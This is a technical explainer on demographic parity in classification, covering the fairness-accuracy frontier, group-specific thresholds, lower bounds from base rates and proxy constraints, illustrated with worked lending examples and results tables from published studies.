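# Demographic parity constraints in classification: the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, and how it is measured

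## What demographic parity requires and what the frontier shows

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is a fairness criterion for decisions that sort people into two classes. A decision rule satisfies it when every group receives the favorable decision at the same rate. For example, if a bank lends to 70% of the men who apply, it must also lend to 70% of the women who apply. In machine learning, the rule is usually a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to label new ones. Requiring demographic parity tends to make a classifier less accurate, and since about 2009 researchers have been studying how much accuracy is lost and how to measure the loss reliably.

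Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains features X, such as income and payment history; a label Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not; and a group A, which has two values and could record sex or race. A classifier h uses the features to decide whether to lend (1) or refuse (0). Its error rate is the share of people for whom the decision differs from the label. Its selection rate in a group is the share of that group it approves. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is 1, which doesn't depend on the classifier. In this example, group 0 has 700 borrowers and a base rate of 80%, and group 1 has 300 borrowers and a base rate of 60%.

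Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, define demographic parity as statistical independence between the decision h(X) and the group A. With two groups this comes down to one equation:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)

The definition of demographic parity does not include the true outcome Y, so in lending, whether approved applicants repay has no effect on whether parity holds. Most of what people like and dislike about the criterion results from this omission.

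Real classifiers almost never satisfy the equality exactly, so the useful quantity is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two selection rates. A lender that approves 75% of group 0 and 65% of group 1 has a gap of 10 points. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, keep the sign of the difference, so a negative gap means the usual disadvantage has reversed; many later papers take the absolute value. Another measure is the ratio of the two rates, which the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines uses. For this lender, the ratio is 0.87. A lender that approved 7.5% and 6.5% would have the same ratio but a gap of only 1 point, so a limit on the gap that looks strict for a common benefit can be very lax for a rare one.

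The largest gap that a constraint allows is its tolerance, δ. The lender's problem is then to

minimize P(h(X) ≠ Y) subject to |P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)| ≤ δ.

Setting δ to 0 requires exact parity, while a large enough δ has no effect. The constraint can always be met, because lending to everybody gives a gap of zero. In the example, doing so also gives an error rate of 26%, since 260 of the 1,000 borrowers default.

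### Origins and two weaknesses

The constraint entered machine learning through work on biased records. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. Calders and Verwer followed in 2010 with *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) credits that work with demographic parity and the difference as its measure, and Feldman and colleagues with the ratio. Calders and Verwer were concerned with data whose labels come from a prejudiced process. If the labels record loan officers' past decisions, and the officers turned down good applicants from group 1, a classifier that learns to match those labels will reproduce the prejudice. Deleting A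 from the data does not solve this, because other features can stand in for it. Zip code, for example, often correlates with race.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, formally defined the property with a tolerance, which for yes-or-no decisions means a gap of at most δ. They noted in its favor that under exact parity, the decision gives no clue to the person's group. But they argued that parity is not enough, because a lender can satisfy it while treating individuals in one group badly. Suppose the lender reviews group 0's applications carefully and approves 75% of them, but approves a random 75% of group 1. The gap is zero, yet the lender can expect to refuse 45 of the 180 people in group 1 who would repay and lend to about 90 of the 120 who would not. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members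 of a group to build up a bad record for the group, and a milder one from hiring, in which firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but choose them with little care. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that this can happen without ill will, because a classifier with little training data for one group will select poorly from that group.

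The other weakness is that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor, one with h(X) = Y for everybody. Such a predictor approves each group at its base rate, so in the example its gap is 20 points. Kamiran and Calders worked out how to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Changing one decision in group 1 moves that group's selection rate by 1/300, while changing one in group 0 moves its rate by only 1/700, so the lender should make all its changes in the smaller group. It approves 60 people from group 1 who will default, and the error rate rises from 0 to 6%. In general, the accuracy lost equals the smaller group's share of the population times the reduction in the gap, here 0.3 × 20 points. If the lender also has to keep the total number of loans fixed, the factor becomes twice the product of the two shares, 0.42, and the loss is 8.4 points. *What Constitutes a Less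 Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) presents the same trade-off as a limit on accuracy, above which no classifier can keep the gap within a given bound. For this lender and a bound of 10 points, the limit is 97%.

How damaging this is depends on what the labels record. If Y records actual repayment, Hardt and colleagues argue convincingly that a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, and it would be strange to require 60 bad loans. If Y records a biased official's past decisions, a classifier that matches them perfectly reproduces the bias that Calders and Verwer wanted to prevent.

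Hardt and colleagues proposed a different constraint, equalized odds, which requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in both groups and the same share of defaulters. A perfect predictor satisfies it whatever the base rates, but a lender who selects carefully in one group and at random in the other violates it. The researchers compared several constraints on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with four racial groups and a hypothetical lender for whom a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good borrower. The most profitable rule kept 80.2% of the maximum profit under equalized odds and 69.8% under exact demographic parity. A single score threshold for everyone, with no fairness constraint, kept 99.3%. These figures measure profit, not error rates. The researchers also used default on any account as the target, which is far more common than default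 on a new loan, because it makes differences between criteria easier to see. The 30% loss under demographic parity is therefore a poor guess for any other lender.

### Where a constraint can act

Pre-processing changes the data before training; Kamiran and Calders, for example, swap the labels of some borderline people or give some records more weight. In-processing builds the constraint into training. Post-processing keeps the trained model but changes its decisions, for instance by setting a separate score threshold for each group.

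Pre-processing, post-processing and in-processing each have a practical drawback. Agarwal and colleagues found in their experiments that classifiers trained on pre-processed data could still be substantially unfair. They also point out that post-processing requires each applicant's group at the moment of decision, and the lender may not have that information. In-processing ties the model to the tolerance it was trained for. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company whose regulator tightens the rules a few months after launch. With most in-processing methods, the company has to retrain the model, which may be infeasible if the model is large.

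### Dominance and the frontier

Whatever method the lender uses, it will have several candidate classifiers, each with an error rate and a gap. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. Here are five invented candidates, all of which favor group 0.

| Classifier | Error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 15% | 18 points |
| Q | 16% | 10 points |
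| R | 18% | 2 points |
| S | 17% | 12 points |
| T | 19% | 6 points |

Q dominates S, with fewer errors and a smaller gap, and R dominates T. A lender who cares only about these two measures therefore has no reason to pick S or T. The choice is between P, Q and R, where moving from one to another improves one measure and worsens the other. Those three pairs of numbers form the frontier of this set. On a chart with the gap on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis, R is at the upper left, Q is lower and further right, and P is lowest and furthest right. S and T lie above the descending line through these three points.

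Which classifiers count as optimal depends on whether the gap is signed or absolute. Kamiran and Calders define dominance with the signed gap, so a classifier that heavily favors group 1 can be optimal. Sakata and Fukuchi use the absolute gap, which rules out such a classifier if another has zero gap and makes at most as many errors.

A frontier also depends on which candidates are compared. P, Q and R are on the frontier of five classifiers, but a better training method or an extra feature might produce one that dominates all three. Sakata and Fukuchi define the optimal frontier over every possible function of the features and the group. This is a much stronger notion, and a handful of trained models is not enough to determine it.

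### Mixing two classifiers

The lender can reach more points than the table lists without training another classifier. Suppose it flips a fair coin for each applicant and uses Q on heads and R on tails. Under this randomized classifier, an applicant's chance of approval is the average of the chances under Q and R, so each group's selection rate is the average of its rates under Q and R. The gap is therefore (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points, and the error rate is also an average, 17%. If the coin lands heads with probability w, the result is w times Q's gap and error rate plus (1 − w) times R's. Varying w from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between R and Q.

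Sometimes the mixture does better than the line, because mixing averages the signed gaps. If one classifier favors group 0 by 4 points, another favors group 1 by 4 points, and both have an error rate of 18%, choosing between them with a fair coin keeps the error rate at 18% and reduces the gap to zero.

Mixing also removes some classifiers from the frontier that no single classifier dominates. A sixth classifier with an error rate of 17.5% and a gap of 6 points would be on the frontier of single classifiers, because Q has a larger gap and R has a higher error rate. But an even mixture of Q and R has an error rate of 17% and the same 6-point gap, so it dominates the sixth classifier.

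With randomization, the frontier is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. If T(δ) is the lowest error rate available at tolerance δ, then an even mixture of the best classifiers at δ₁ and δ₂ has a gap of at most (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 and an error rate of exactly (T(δ₁) + T(δ₂))/2. The best classifier at the middle tolerance therefore does at least as well as the mixture. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban prove this for a family of gap measures in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024). Mixing two classifiers is enough to reach any point on the frontier. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) contains the matching theorem for separation, the condition behind equalized odds, where randomizing between at most two deterministic predictors gets arbitrarily close to every point of the frontier.

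Because the frontier is convex, removing the first points of the gap adds the least error. Going from P to Q cuts the gap by 8 points and adds one point of error, while going from Q to R cuts it by another 8 and adds two. Kamiran and Calders give the intuition for classifiers that produce scores, where the least certain decisions change first and some of those changes correct mistakes. Exact parity cost the credit-score lender 30.2% of its profit. Flipping a fair coin for each applicant to choose between the most profitable rule and the parity rule would halve every gap between groups and cost 15.1%, and a better-designed rule might cost less. With the coin flip, however, two applicants with identical files can get different answers, which some lenders will not be able to defend.

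### Measured points and true points

The discussion so far assumes that the error rate and the gap are known. But they are properties of the whole population of future applicants, and the lender has only its records. The lender usually divides these records at random into three parts. It fits classifiers on the training data, chooses between them or adjusts their settings on the validation data, and measures the error rate and gap of the final classifier on the test data, which it has not used in any earlier step.

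Separating training data from test data matters because a classifier can fit chance patterns in its training data, so it may satisfy the constraint exactly there and still show a clear gap on new people. Agarwal and colleagues partly allow for this by loosening each constraint slightly to cover sampling error. Kamiran and Calders alter labels in the training data but leave the test data unchanged.

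Even on fresh data a measured point is only an estimate. Suppose the lender tests Q on 1,000 new people, again 700 and 300, and finds selection rates of 75% and 65%. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.75 × 0.25/700 + 0.65 × 0.35/300) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points, so a 95% interval around the measured 10 points runs from roughly 4 to 16. The error rate of 16% has a standard error of only 1.2 points. The gap is much the noisier of the two, and about three quarters of its variance comes from the 300 people in the smaller group. Hardt and colleagues could reasonably ignore sampling error with 300,000 scores. A lender with a thousand test cases cannot.

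Taking the absolute value also biases the measured gap upward. On a test set of this size, a classifier with a true gap of zero will show a gap of about 2.5 points on average, because chance differences in either direction count as positive.

Drawing a frontier through measured points makes matters worse, because it selects the classifiers that did best on this test set, partly by luck. If twenty classifiers have the same true error rate and the same true gap but make their mistakes on different people, their measured points will scatter. The lower left edge of that scatter will probably look like a trade-off curve, even though there is no trade-off between the classifiers.

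## Separate thresholds for each group: the exact frontier when probabilities are known

A lender who knew every applicant's true probability of repaying, given the applicant's features and group, would not have to worry about sampling error. That lender could write down the most accurate classifier at every tolerance, and therefore the whole frontier. No real lender knows these probabilities, but this frontier explains much of the shape of the curves that people measure in practice.

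An applicant repays with probability η = P(Y = 1 | X, A), and the two groups make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the population. With no fairness constraint, the lender makes the fewest errors by approving everyone whose η is above 1/2. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. It still makes errors, because people with a 70% chance of repaying default 30% of the time. The most accurate classifier under a demographic parity constraint also compares η with a threshold, but the threshold differs between the groups.

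### Deriving the rule

Let group 0 be the favored group, so that the signed gap is group 0's selection rate minus group 1's. Fix a penalty weight λ of zero or more, and look for the classifier that minimizes

error rate + λ × signed gap.

Consider one applicant out of n. Approving this person is a mistake with probability 1 − η, and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so approving instead of refusing changes the expected error rate by (1 − 2η)/n. It also changes the gap. Group 0 has nπ₀ members, so one more approval there widens the gap by 1/(nπ₀), while one more approval in group 1 narrows it by 1/(nπ₁). Leaving out the common factor 1/n, approval changes the penalized sum by

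1 − 2η + λ/π₀ for a member of group 0, and
1 − 2η − λ/π₁ for a member of group 1.

Each applicant adds to the sum separately, so the lender should approve exactly those people for whom the change is negative. That means approving when

η > 1/2 + λ/(2π₀) in group 0, and
η > 1/2 − λ/(2π₁) in group 1.

This rule minimizes the penalized sum, and it also gives the lender what it wanted, the lowest error rate at a given tolerance. Suppose the rule has a gap of d, with d at least zero, and compare it with any other classifier whose gap is at most d. The other classifier's penalized sum is at least as high and its penalty term is no higher, so its error rate must be at least as high. The rule is therefore the most accurate classifier at tolerance d.

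As λ rises, group 0's selection rate falls and group 1's rises, so the gap shrinks steadily. To meet a tolerance, the lender finds the smallest λ that brings the gap within it. Each new λ requires new thresholds but not a new model. When the probabilities vary continuously, the best rule needs no random choices. But if many applicants share the same probability, for instance because the lender sorts them into ten risk bands, the gap jumps when a threshold crosses a band. To land exactly on the tolerance, the lender then has to choose at random among the people in that band.

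Menon and Williamson derived group thresholds of this kind for approximate parity in 2017, and knew of no earlier derivation except for exact parity. They observed that the gap measures how well the decision predicts a person's group. The lender therefore wants a decision that predicts the label well and the group badly, and both aims can be written as weighted classification errors. Their formula leaves the user to tune the penalty weight. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban connected that weight to the tolerance using the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical test with a fixed false-alarm rate. In their use of it, the tolerance replaces the false-alarm rate and accuracy replaces power. They also proved that these threshold rules cover the entire frontier as λ runs from zero to the value that gives parity, so any other optimal classifier has the same error rate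 and gap as one of them. Their general theorem is the safer starting point for programming the rule, because the February 2024 version of the paper omits the 2 in the denominator when it restates the thresholds for demographic parity.

The same derivation covers unequal losses from the two kinds of error and more than two groups. In the credit-score example of Hardt and colleagues, a bad loan costs the lender 4.6 times as much as a missed good one, so the starting threshold is 82% instead of 50%. The constraint still raises it in one group and lowers it in the other. With more than two groups, Zeng and colleagues show that under exact parity each group a has a threshold of 1/2 + t_a/(2π_a), where the t_a sum to zero.

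All of these formulas depend on group size. For the lender with 700 borrowers in group 0 and 300 in group 1, the smaller group's threshold moves 7/3 times as far as the larger group's. Kamiran and Calders found a more extreme result for a perfect predictor, where all the changes fall on the smaller group.

### A worked example

In an example with two groups of equal size, the probabilities of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 0 and 0.8 in group 1. The base rates are then 50% and 40%.

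With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the lender approves half of group 0. In group 1 it approves the people with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the group, so the gap in approval rates is 12.5 percentage points. The error rate is 25% in group 0 and 28.75% in group 1, or 26.875% overall.

Since both population shares are 1/2, the thresholds under a penalty weight λ are 0.5 + λ for group 0 and 0.5 − λ for group 1. Group 0's selection rate falls to 0.5 − λ and group 1's rises to 0.375 + 1.25λ, which leaves a gap of 0.125 − 2.25λ. The gap reaches zero at λ = 0.0556, where the lender approves 44.4% of each group.

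| Gap | λ | Threshold, group 0 | Threshold, group 1 | Selection rates | Error rate | Extra errors per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 points | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50.0% and 37.5% | 26.88% | 0 |
| 9.4 points | 0.014 | 0.514 | 0.486 | 48.6% and 39.2% | 26.90% | 2 |
| 6.25 points | 0.028 | 0.528 | 0.472 | 47.2% and 41.0% | 26.96% | 9 |
| 3.1 points | 0.042 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 45.8% and 42.7% | 27.07% | 20 |
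| 0 | 0.056 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 44.4% and 44.4% | 27.22% | 35 |

The extra error has a simple formula. Refusing someone in group 0 whose probability is 0.5 + u, instead of approving them, adds 2u expected errors. Adding this up for everyone between 0.5 and 0.5 + λ gives λ². The same sum in group 1 gives 1.25λ², because the group's members are packed into a shorter range, and the average over the two groups is 1.125λ². Replacing λ by its value at gap d, which is (0.125 − d)/2.25, gives

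extra error = 0.222 × (0.125 − d)².

Closing half the gap therefore raises the error rate by a quarter as much as exact parity does, and closing three quarters of it raises the error rate by a little over half as much. Exact parity raises the error rate by 0.35 points.

### Why the first steps are cheap

As Kamiran and Calders observed, the least certain decisions change first. Refusing rather than approving an applicant with a 51% chance of repaying raises the chance of a mistake from 49% to 51%. In a population of 10,000, exact parity requires the lender to refuse about 278 people in group 0 it would otherwise approve, and to approve about 347 more in group 1. These 625 changed decisions add only 35 errors. Closing half the gap takes half as many changes, and each change adds half as many errors on average.

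The penalty weight is also the slope of the frontier, which is the error added per point of gap closed. In the example, this slope starts at zero. Near parity, closing one more point of the gap adds about 0.056 points of error.

Convexity guarantees that the first steps toward parity add no more error than later ones, but not that they add little. With a perfect predictor, every step adds error at the same rate. If the lender in the example could foresee every default, closing the 10-point gap between the base rates would add 5 points of error, or half a point for each point of the gap. Menon and Williamson compare two artificial data sets. In one, the features determine the label completely, and the frontier is a straight line wherever there is a trade-off. In the other, the probability of a positive label rises gradually along an S-shaped curve, and the frontier bends. So a lender with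 noisy predictions makes many more errors to begin with, but adds fewer by moving to parity.

In the example, any tolerance of 12.5 points or more causes no loss of accuracy. Menon and Williamson express the loss in terms of how closely the label and the group are related. Parity lowers accuracy a lot when the features that predict whether someone is a safe borrower also predict their group, and only a little when being a safe borrower has little to do with group membership.

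### When the lender may not use the group

Separate thresholds mean that two applicants with the same probability of repaying can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. The law may forbid this, or the lender may not record the group. The lender could instead move a single threshold for everyone, but this usually can't produce parity, as Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. In the example, a common threshold t of up to 0.8 leaves a gap of t/4, so the gap disappears only when the lender approves everybody or nobody. Halving the gap takes a common threshold of 0.25, which raises the error rate to 33.9%, compared with 26.96% when separate thresholds are used to halve it.

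The lender can do better than this without knowing the group. It needs two probabilities for each applicant, both based on the features alone: the probability η(x) that the applicant repays, and the probability q(x) that the applicant belongs to group 0. An approval now widens the expected gap by q(x)/π₀ − (1 − q(x))/π₁, up to the factor 1/n. Putting this in place of 1/π₀ in the derivation gives the best rule, which is to approve when

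η(x) > 1/2 + (λ/2) × [q(x)/π₀ − (1 − q(x))/π₁].

Menon and Williamson derive this formula, as do Zeng and colleagues. The threshold now varies from person to person. It is higher for applicants whose features suggest group 0, lower for those whose features suggest group 1, and stays at 1/2 for anyone whose features don't suggest either group. If q(x) is always 0 or 1, the formula reduces to the two group thresholds, so the rule that uses the group is a special case, as *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also notes.

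This rule can never beat separate thresholds, because a lender who knows the group can ignore it and make the same decisions as one who doesn't. The extra loss of accuracy arises because each changed decision closes less of the gap. With groups of equal size, refusing someone who certainly belongs to group 0 narrows the gap by 2/n. If the lender is only 75% sure, the same refusal narrows it by 1/n on average, since one time in four the applicant belongs to group 1 and the refusal widens the gap. The refusal reduces accuracy by the same amount in both cases, but the unsure lender has to change more decisions to close the same gap, including some further from the borderline.

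The difference can be large. Suppose that in the example an applicant's file contains only the probability of repaying, which means the same in both groups. Below 0.8, an applicant is slightly more likely to come from group 1, with q = 0.444. Above 0.8, everyone comes from group 0. The best rule that reaches parity approves people between 0.454 and 0.8, refuses people between 0.8 and 0.914, and approves everyone above that. Its error rate is 31.2%, so parity adds 4.3 percentage points, about twelve times as much as with separate thresholds. The rule refuses applicants with a 90% chance of repaying but lends to applicants with a 46% chance, because everyone above 0.8 is in group 0 and refusing those closest to 0.8 lowers that group's approval rate with the least added error.

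Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the same rule using a bias score. They start from the most accurate classifier and score each person by the reduction in the gap from reversing the decision, divided by the resulting loss of accuracy. The lender then reverses decisions from the highest score downward until the gap is within the tolerance. In the example, someone at 0.85 has a score of 2/0.7, or about 2.9, because reversing the decision certainly affects group 0 but loses a lot of accuracy. Someone at 0.47 has a higher score, 0.222/0.06 or about 3.7, because the reversal narrows the gap only a little but loses almost no accuracy. Parity requires reversing every decision with a score above 2.4, which includes both.

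Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to methods that use the group during training but produce a classifier that doesn't take it as an input. They argue that when other features partly reveal the group, such a classifier treats members of the same group differently depending on those features, and that when the correlation is strong, it also indirectly treats the groups differently. They also found that it gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity than using the group openly. The example shows both the different treatment within a group and the worse trade-off, because the lender refuses some of the safest applicants in group 0 and accepts riskier members of the same group.

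An applicant's file usually contains much more than one number, so the extra loss of accuracy will often be smaller than in the example. The better the features predict the group, the closer the rule comes to separate thresholds. If they predict it perfectly, there is no extra loss, but the lender is then in effect using the group. The rule therefore serves its usual purpose poorly, because it performs best when the ban on using the group has the least effect.

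In practice, the lender would fit one model for repayment and another for group membership, then combine them with the formula, as Menon and Williamson suggest. This still requires group labels in the training data. With several sensitive features at once, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the shift in a person's threshold is a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group.

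### A lower bound from base rates

The exact frontier depends on every applicant's probability. A much cruder limit requires only the base rates. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that for any classifier,

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ difference in base rates − gap.

The proof takes two steps. Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, with b₀ the larger, and let r₀ and r₁ be the selection rates and E₀ and E₁ the error rates within the groups. First, a group's base rate and its selection rate can differ by at most its error rate, because every person whose decision matches their label counts the same way in both. So b₀ − r₀ ≤ E₀ and r₁ − b₁ ≤ E₁. Next, split the difference in base rates into three parts:

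b₀ − b₁ = (b₀ − r₀) + (r₀ − r₁) + (r₁ − b₁).

The first part is at most E₀, the middle part is at most the gap, and the last part is at most E₁. Subtracting the gap from both sides gives the bound.

Under exact parity, therefore, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. The overall error rate is at least the smaller group's population share times the base-rate difference. For the lender with 700 and 300 borrowers and a 20-point difference in base rates, this is 6%, the figure Kamiran and Calders found for a perfect predictor. So the bound is tight when the lender can foresee every outcome. Zhao and Gordon show that the bound is also tight when everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does. A classifier that gives everybody the same answer then satisfies parity but gets one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so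 the error rates sum to exactly 1, which is the base-rate difference.

With realistic uncertainty, the bound is loose. In the uniform example, the base rates differ by 10 points, so at parity the two error rates must sum to at least 10%, but they sum to 54.4%. Nearly all of that error comes from noise in the outcomes and would occur without any constraint. When the gap in selection rates is 12.5 points, the bound is negative and rules nothing out.

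Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows the same result on real data. They used Adult, a standard data set drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rate is 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the person's sex from the first network's internal features. The first network is penalized when the adversary predicts correctly. The last column of the table is the base-rate difference of 19.7 points minus the measured gap.

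| Weight on the adversary | Error rate | Gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points | 28.6% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 16.9% |

Between the first row and the third, the bound rises by almost 16 points while the actual sum rises by 2. A lender who relied on the bound would badly overestimate the accuracy lost to parity. The bound is of little use except to rule out claims of high accuracy with a small gap when base rates differ a lot.

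The last row also shows how far a trained model can be from the frontier. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 cuts the gap by 0.4 points and adds 3.5 points of error. Using the network from the third row for a random 87.5% of people and predicting a low income for the rest gives the same gap with much less error, about 17.6%. Most of the extra error at weight 50 therefore comes from the training method and isn't required for parity.

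### Frontiers for one kind of model

The exact frontier assumes probabilities that nobody has. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) estimates the frontier from soft labels. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, instead look for the best trade-off that a given kind of model can reach with any fairness method. This curve is arguably more relevant to a company that has already chosen a particular network. It can't be better than the exact frontier, and it may be worse because the network may be unable to represent the best rule.

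Searching over all the settings of a large network is intractable, so Chai and colleagues search over four numbers, the true positive and true negative rates in each group. Once the base rates and population shares are known, accuracy and the signed gap are linear functions of these rates, so the most accurate combination at a given tolerance is quick to compute. The kind of model affects the calculation only through limits on accuracy. Overall accuracy can't exceed what the model achieves with ordinary training, and accuracy within a group can't exceed the higher of what the model achieves on that group when trained on everybody and when trained on that group alone.

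The calculation may select four rates that satisfy these limits but that no actual model has, so the curve is an optimistic bound. The argument behind the base-rate bound implies that some combination of the four rates gives exact parity with no loss of accuracy as long as the two groups' ordinary error rates sum to at least the difference in base rates. In the uniform example, the error rates sum to 53.75% and the base rates differ by 10 points, so the calculation would show no loss of accuracy, although the true loss is 0.35 points.

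Chai and colleagues nevertheless report that their frontier for demographic parity falls noticeably as the tolerance tightens. On Adult, the limits they list do not seem able to produce such a fall. Their network's ordinary error rate on that dataset is 14.8%, and about two thirds of the people are men, so the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 22%, which is more than the difference in base rates. Either the calculation includes a restriction that the paper doesn't state, or the plotted curve has some other source. Until that is clear, the distance between a method and this frontier is weak evidence of how much the method could improve.

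Chai and colleagues also propose a method that retrains only the last layer of a network and gives each group its own constant term. If the other weights in that layer stay fixed, separate constant terms are equivalent to separate thresholds. They tested the method on Adult, on COMPAS (records of US defendants, where the task is to predict reoffending within two years) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities with labels for attractiveness), and averaged three runs on each.

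| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Gap, ordinary training | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.2% | 17.7 points | 83.6% | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 22.9 points | 64.2% | 1.3 points |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 18.6 points | 81.2% | 2.9 points |

Removing most of the gap lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 1.5 points on each data set. That is several times the loss in the uniform example, but the starting gaps are also larger, and in that example the loss grows with the square of the reduction in the gap. The losses are uncertain by a large fraction of their size, because there were only three runs and the reported spread around each accuracy figure was about half a point to a point.

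## Training under the constraint: the reductions method of 2018

A lender who doesn't know the true probabilities has to learn a classifier from past records. Most training methods can't directly minimize the error rate on those records while keeping the gap within the tolerance, because they rely on gradients. They calculate how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect some quantity, then move the parameters in the direction that improves it. But a selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the size of their group. A tiny change usually moves nobody across the decision boundary, so the rate stays the same and the gradient is zero. When one of the 300 people in group 1 crosses, that group's rate jumps by a third of a percentage point. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, point out the same flatness in the ratio of selection rates.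 They add that the ratio is not a convex function of the parameters, which makes the best solution hard to find.

The error rate is also a count, but the standard remedy of replacing the count with a smooth loss works well there. In logistic regression, this loss grows as a person's score moves further to the wrong side of the boundary. With suitable scaling it is never below the count, so a low loss guarantees few errors. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, note that the usual smooth proxies for selection counts are not upper bounds of this kind. The gap is also a difference, so a guarantee would have to bound it from above and below. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2019. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, tested the two bounds on a small artificial data set and found that no classifier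 could satisfy both at any symmetric tolerance up to 1.13. Any symmetric tolerance loose enough to be satisfied therefore guaranteed nothing, because the gap can never exceed 1.

### Proxies for the gap

Kamishima and colleagues had already added a penalty on discrimination to the loss of logistic regression in 2011. Zafar and colleagues used a constraint instead. They limited the covariance between a person's group z, coded 0 or 1, and the person's signed distance d(x) from the decision boundary:

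−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c,

where z̄ is the average of z. For a linear classifier this is a convex constraint, so standard software finds the best solution. The classifier also doesn't need the person's group at the moment of decision. Zafar and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off as Pareto optimal, which is true of the loss and the covariance. It needn't be true of the error rate and the gap.

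With two groups, the covariance equals π₀π₁ times the difference between the groups' average distances. The constraint therefore equalizes average scores, but groups with the same average score can have very different selection rates. Suppose 60% of group 0 score +1 and the other 40% score −1, for an average of 0.2. In group 1, 30% score +1, 10% score +5 and 60% score −1, which also averages 0.2. The covariance is zero, but the lender approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

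Subtracting 2 from every score leaves the covariance at zero, but the lender now approves nobody in group 0 and 10% of group 1. The gap has changed from 20 points in favor of group 0 to 10 points in favor of group 1. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the covariance never depends on the model's constant term, and *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives an equivalent constraint that does not include the decision threshold.

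Extreme scores like the +5 occur in real data. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on Adult and COMPAS and found that 7.6% and 5.1% of people, respectively, lay unusually far from the boundary, almost all on the positive side. A flexible model can meet the covariance constraint by moving a few people far from the boundary, which changes the average score a lot but barely changes the selection rate. Lohaus and colleagues measured this effect with a linear model and a more flexible one, setting the allowed covariance to zero. In their version of CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person is smiling, and the Dutch data come from the 2001 census. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, first without the constraint and then with it.

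| Data set and model | Difference in average scores | Gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear | 0.86, then 0.00 | 25, then 0 points | 19%, then 24% |
| Adult, flexible | 0.52, then 0.02 | 21, then 20 points | 18%, then 18% |
| CelebA, linear | 0.51, then 0.02 | 25, then 21 points | 16%, then 16% |
| CelebA, flexible | 0.46, then 0.02 | 20, then 17 points | 15%, then 15% |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.59, then 0.03 | 17, then 3 points | 19%, then 23% |
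| Dutch census, flexible | 0.50, then 0.07 | 16, then 13 points | 19%, then 20% |

The constraint nearly eliminated the difference in average scores in every row, but it came close to parity in only two. One of those was the linear model on Adult, which reached parity by giving everyone the same prediction. A researcher who plotted error against covariance for the flexible model on Adult would conclude that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, even though the parity gap had barely changed.

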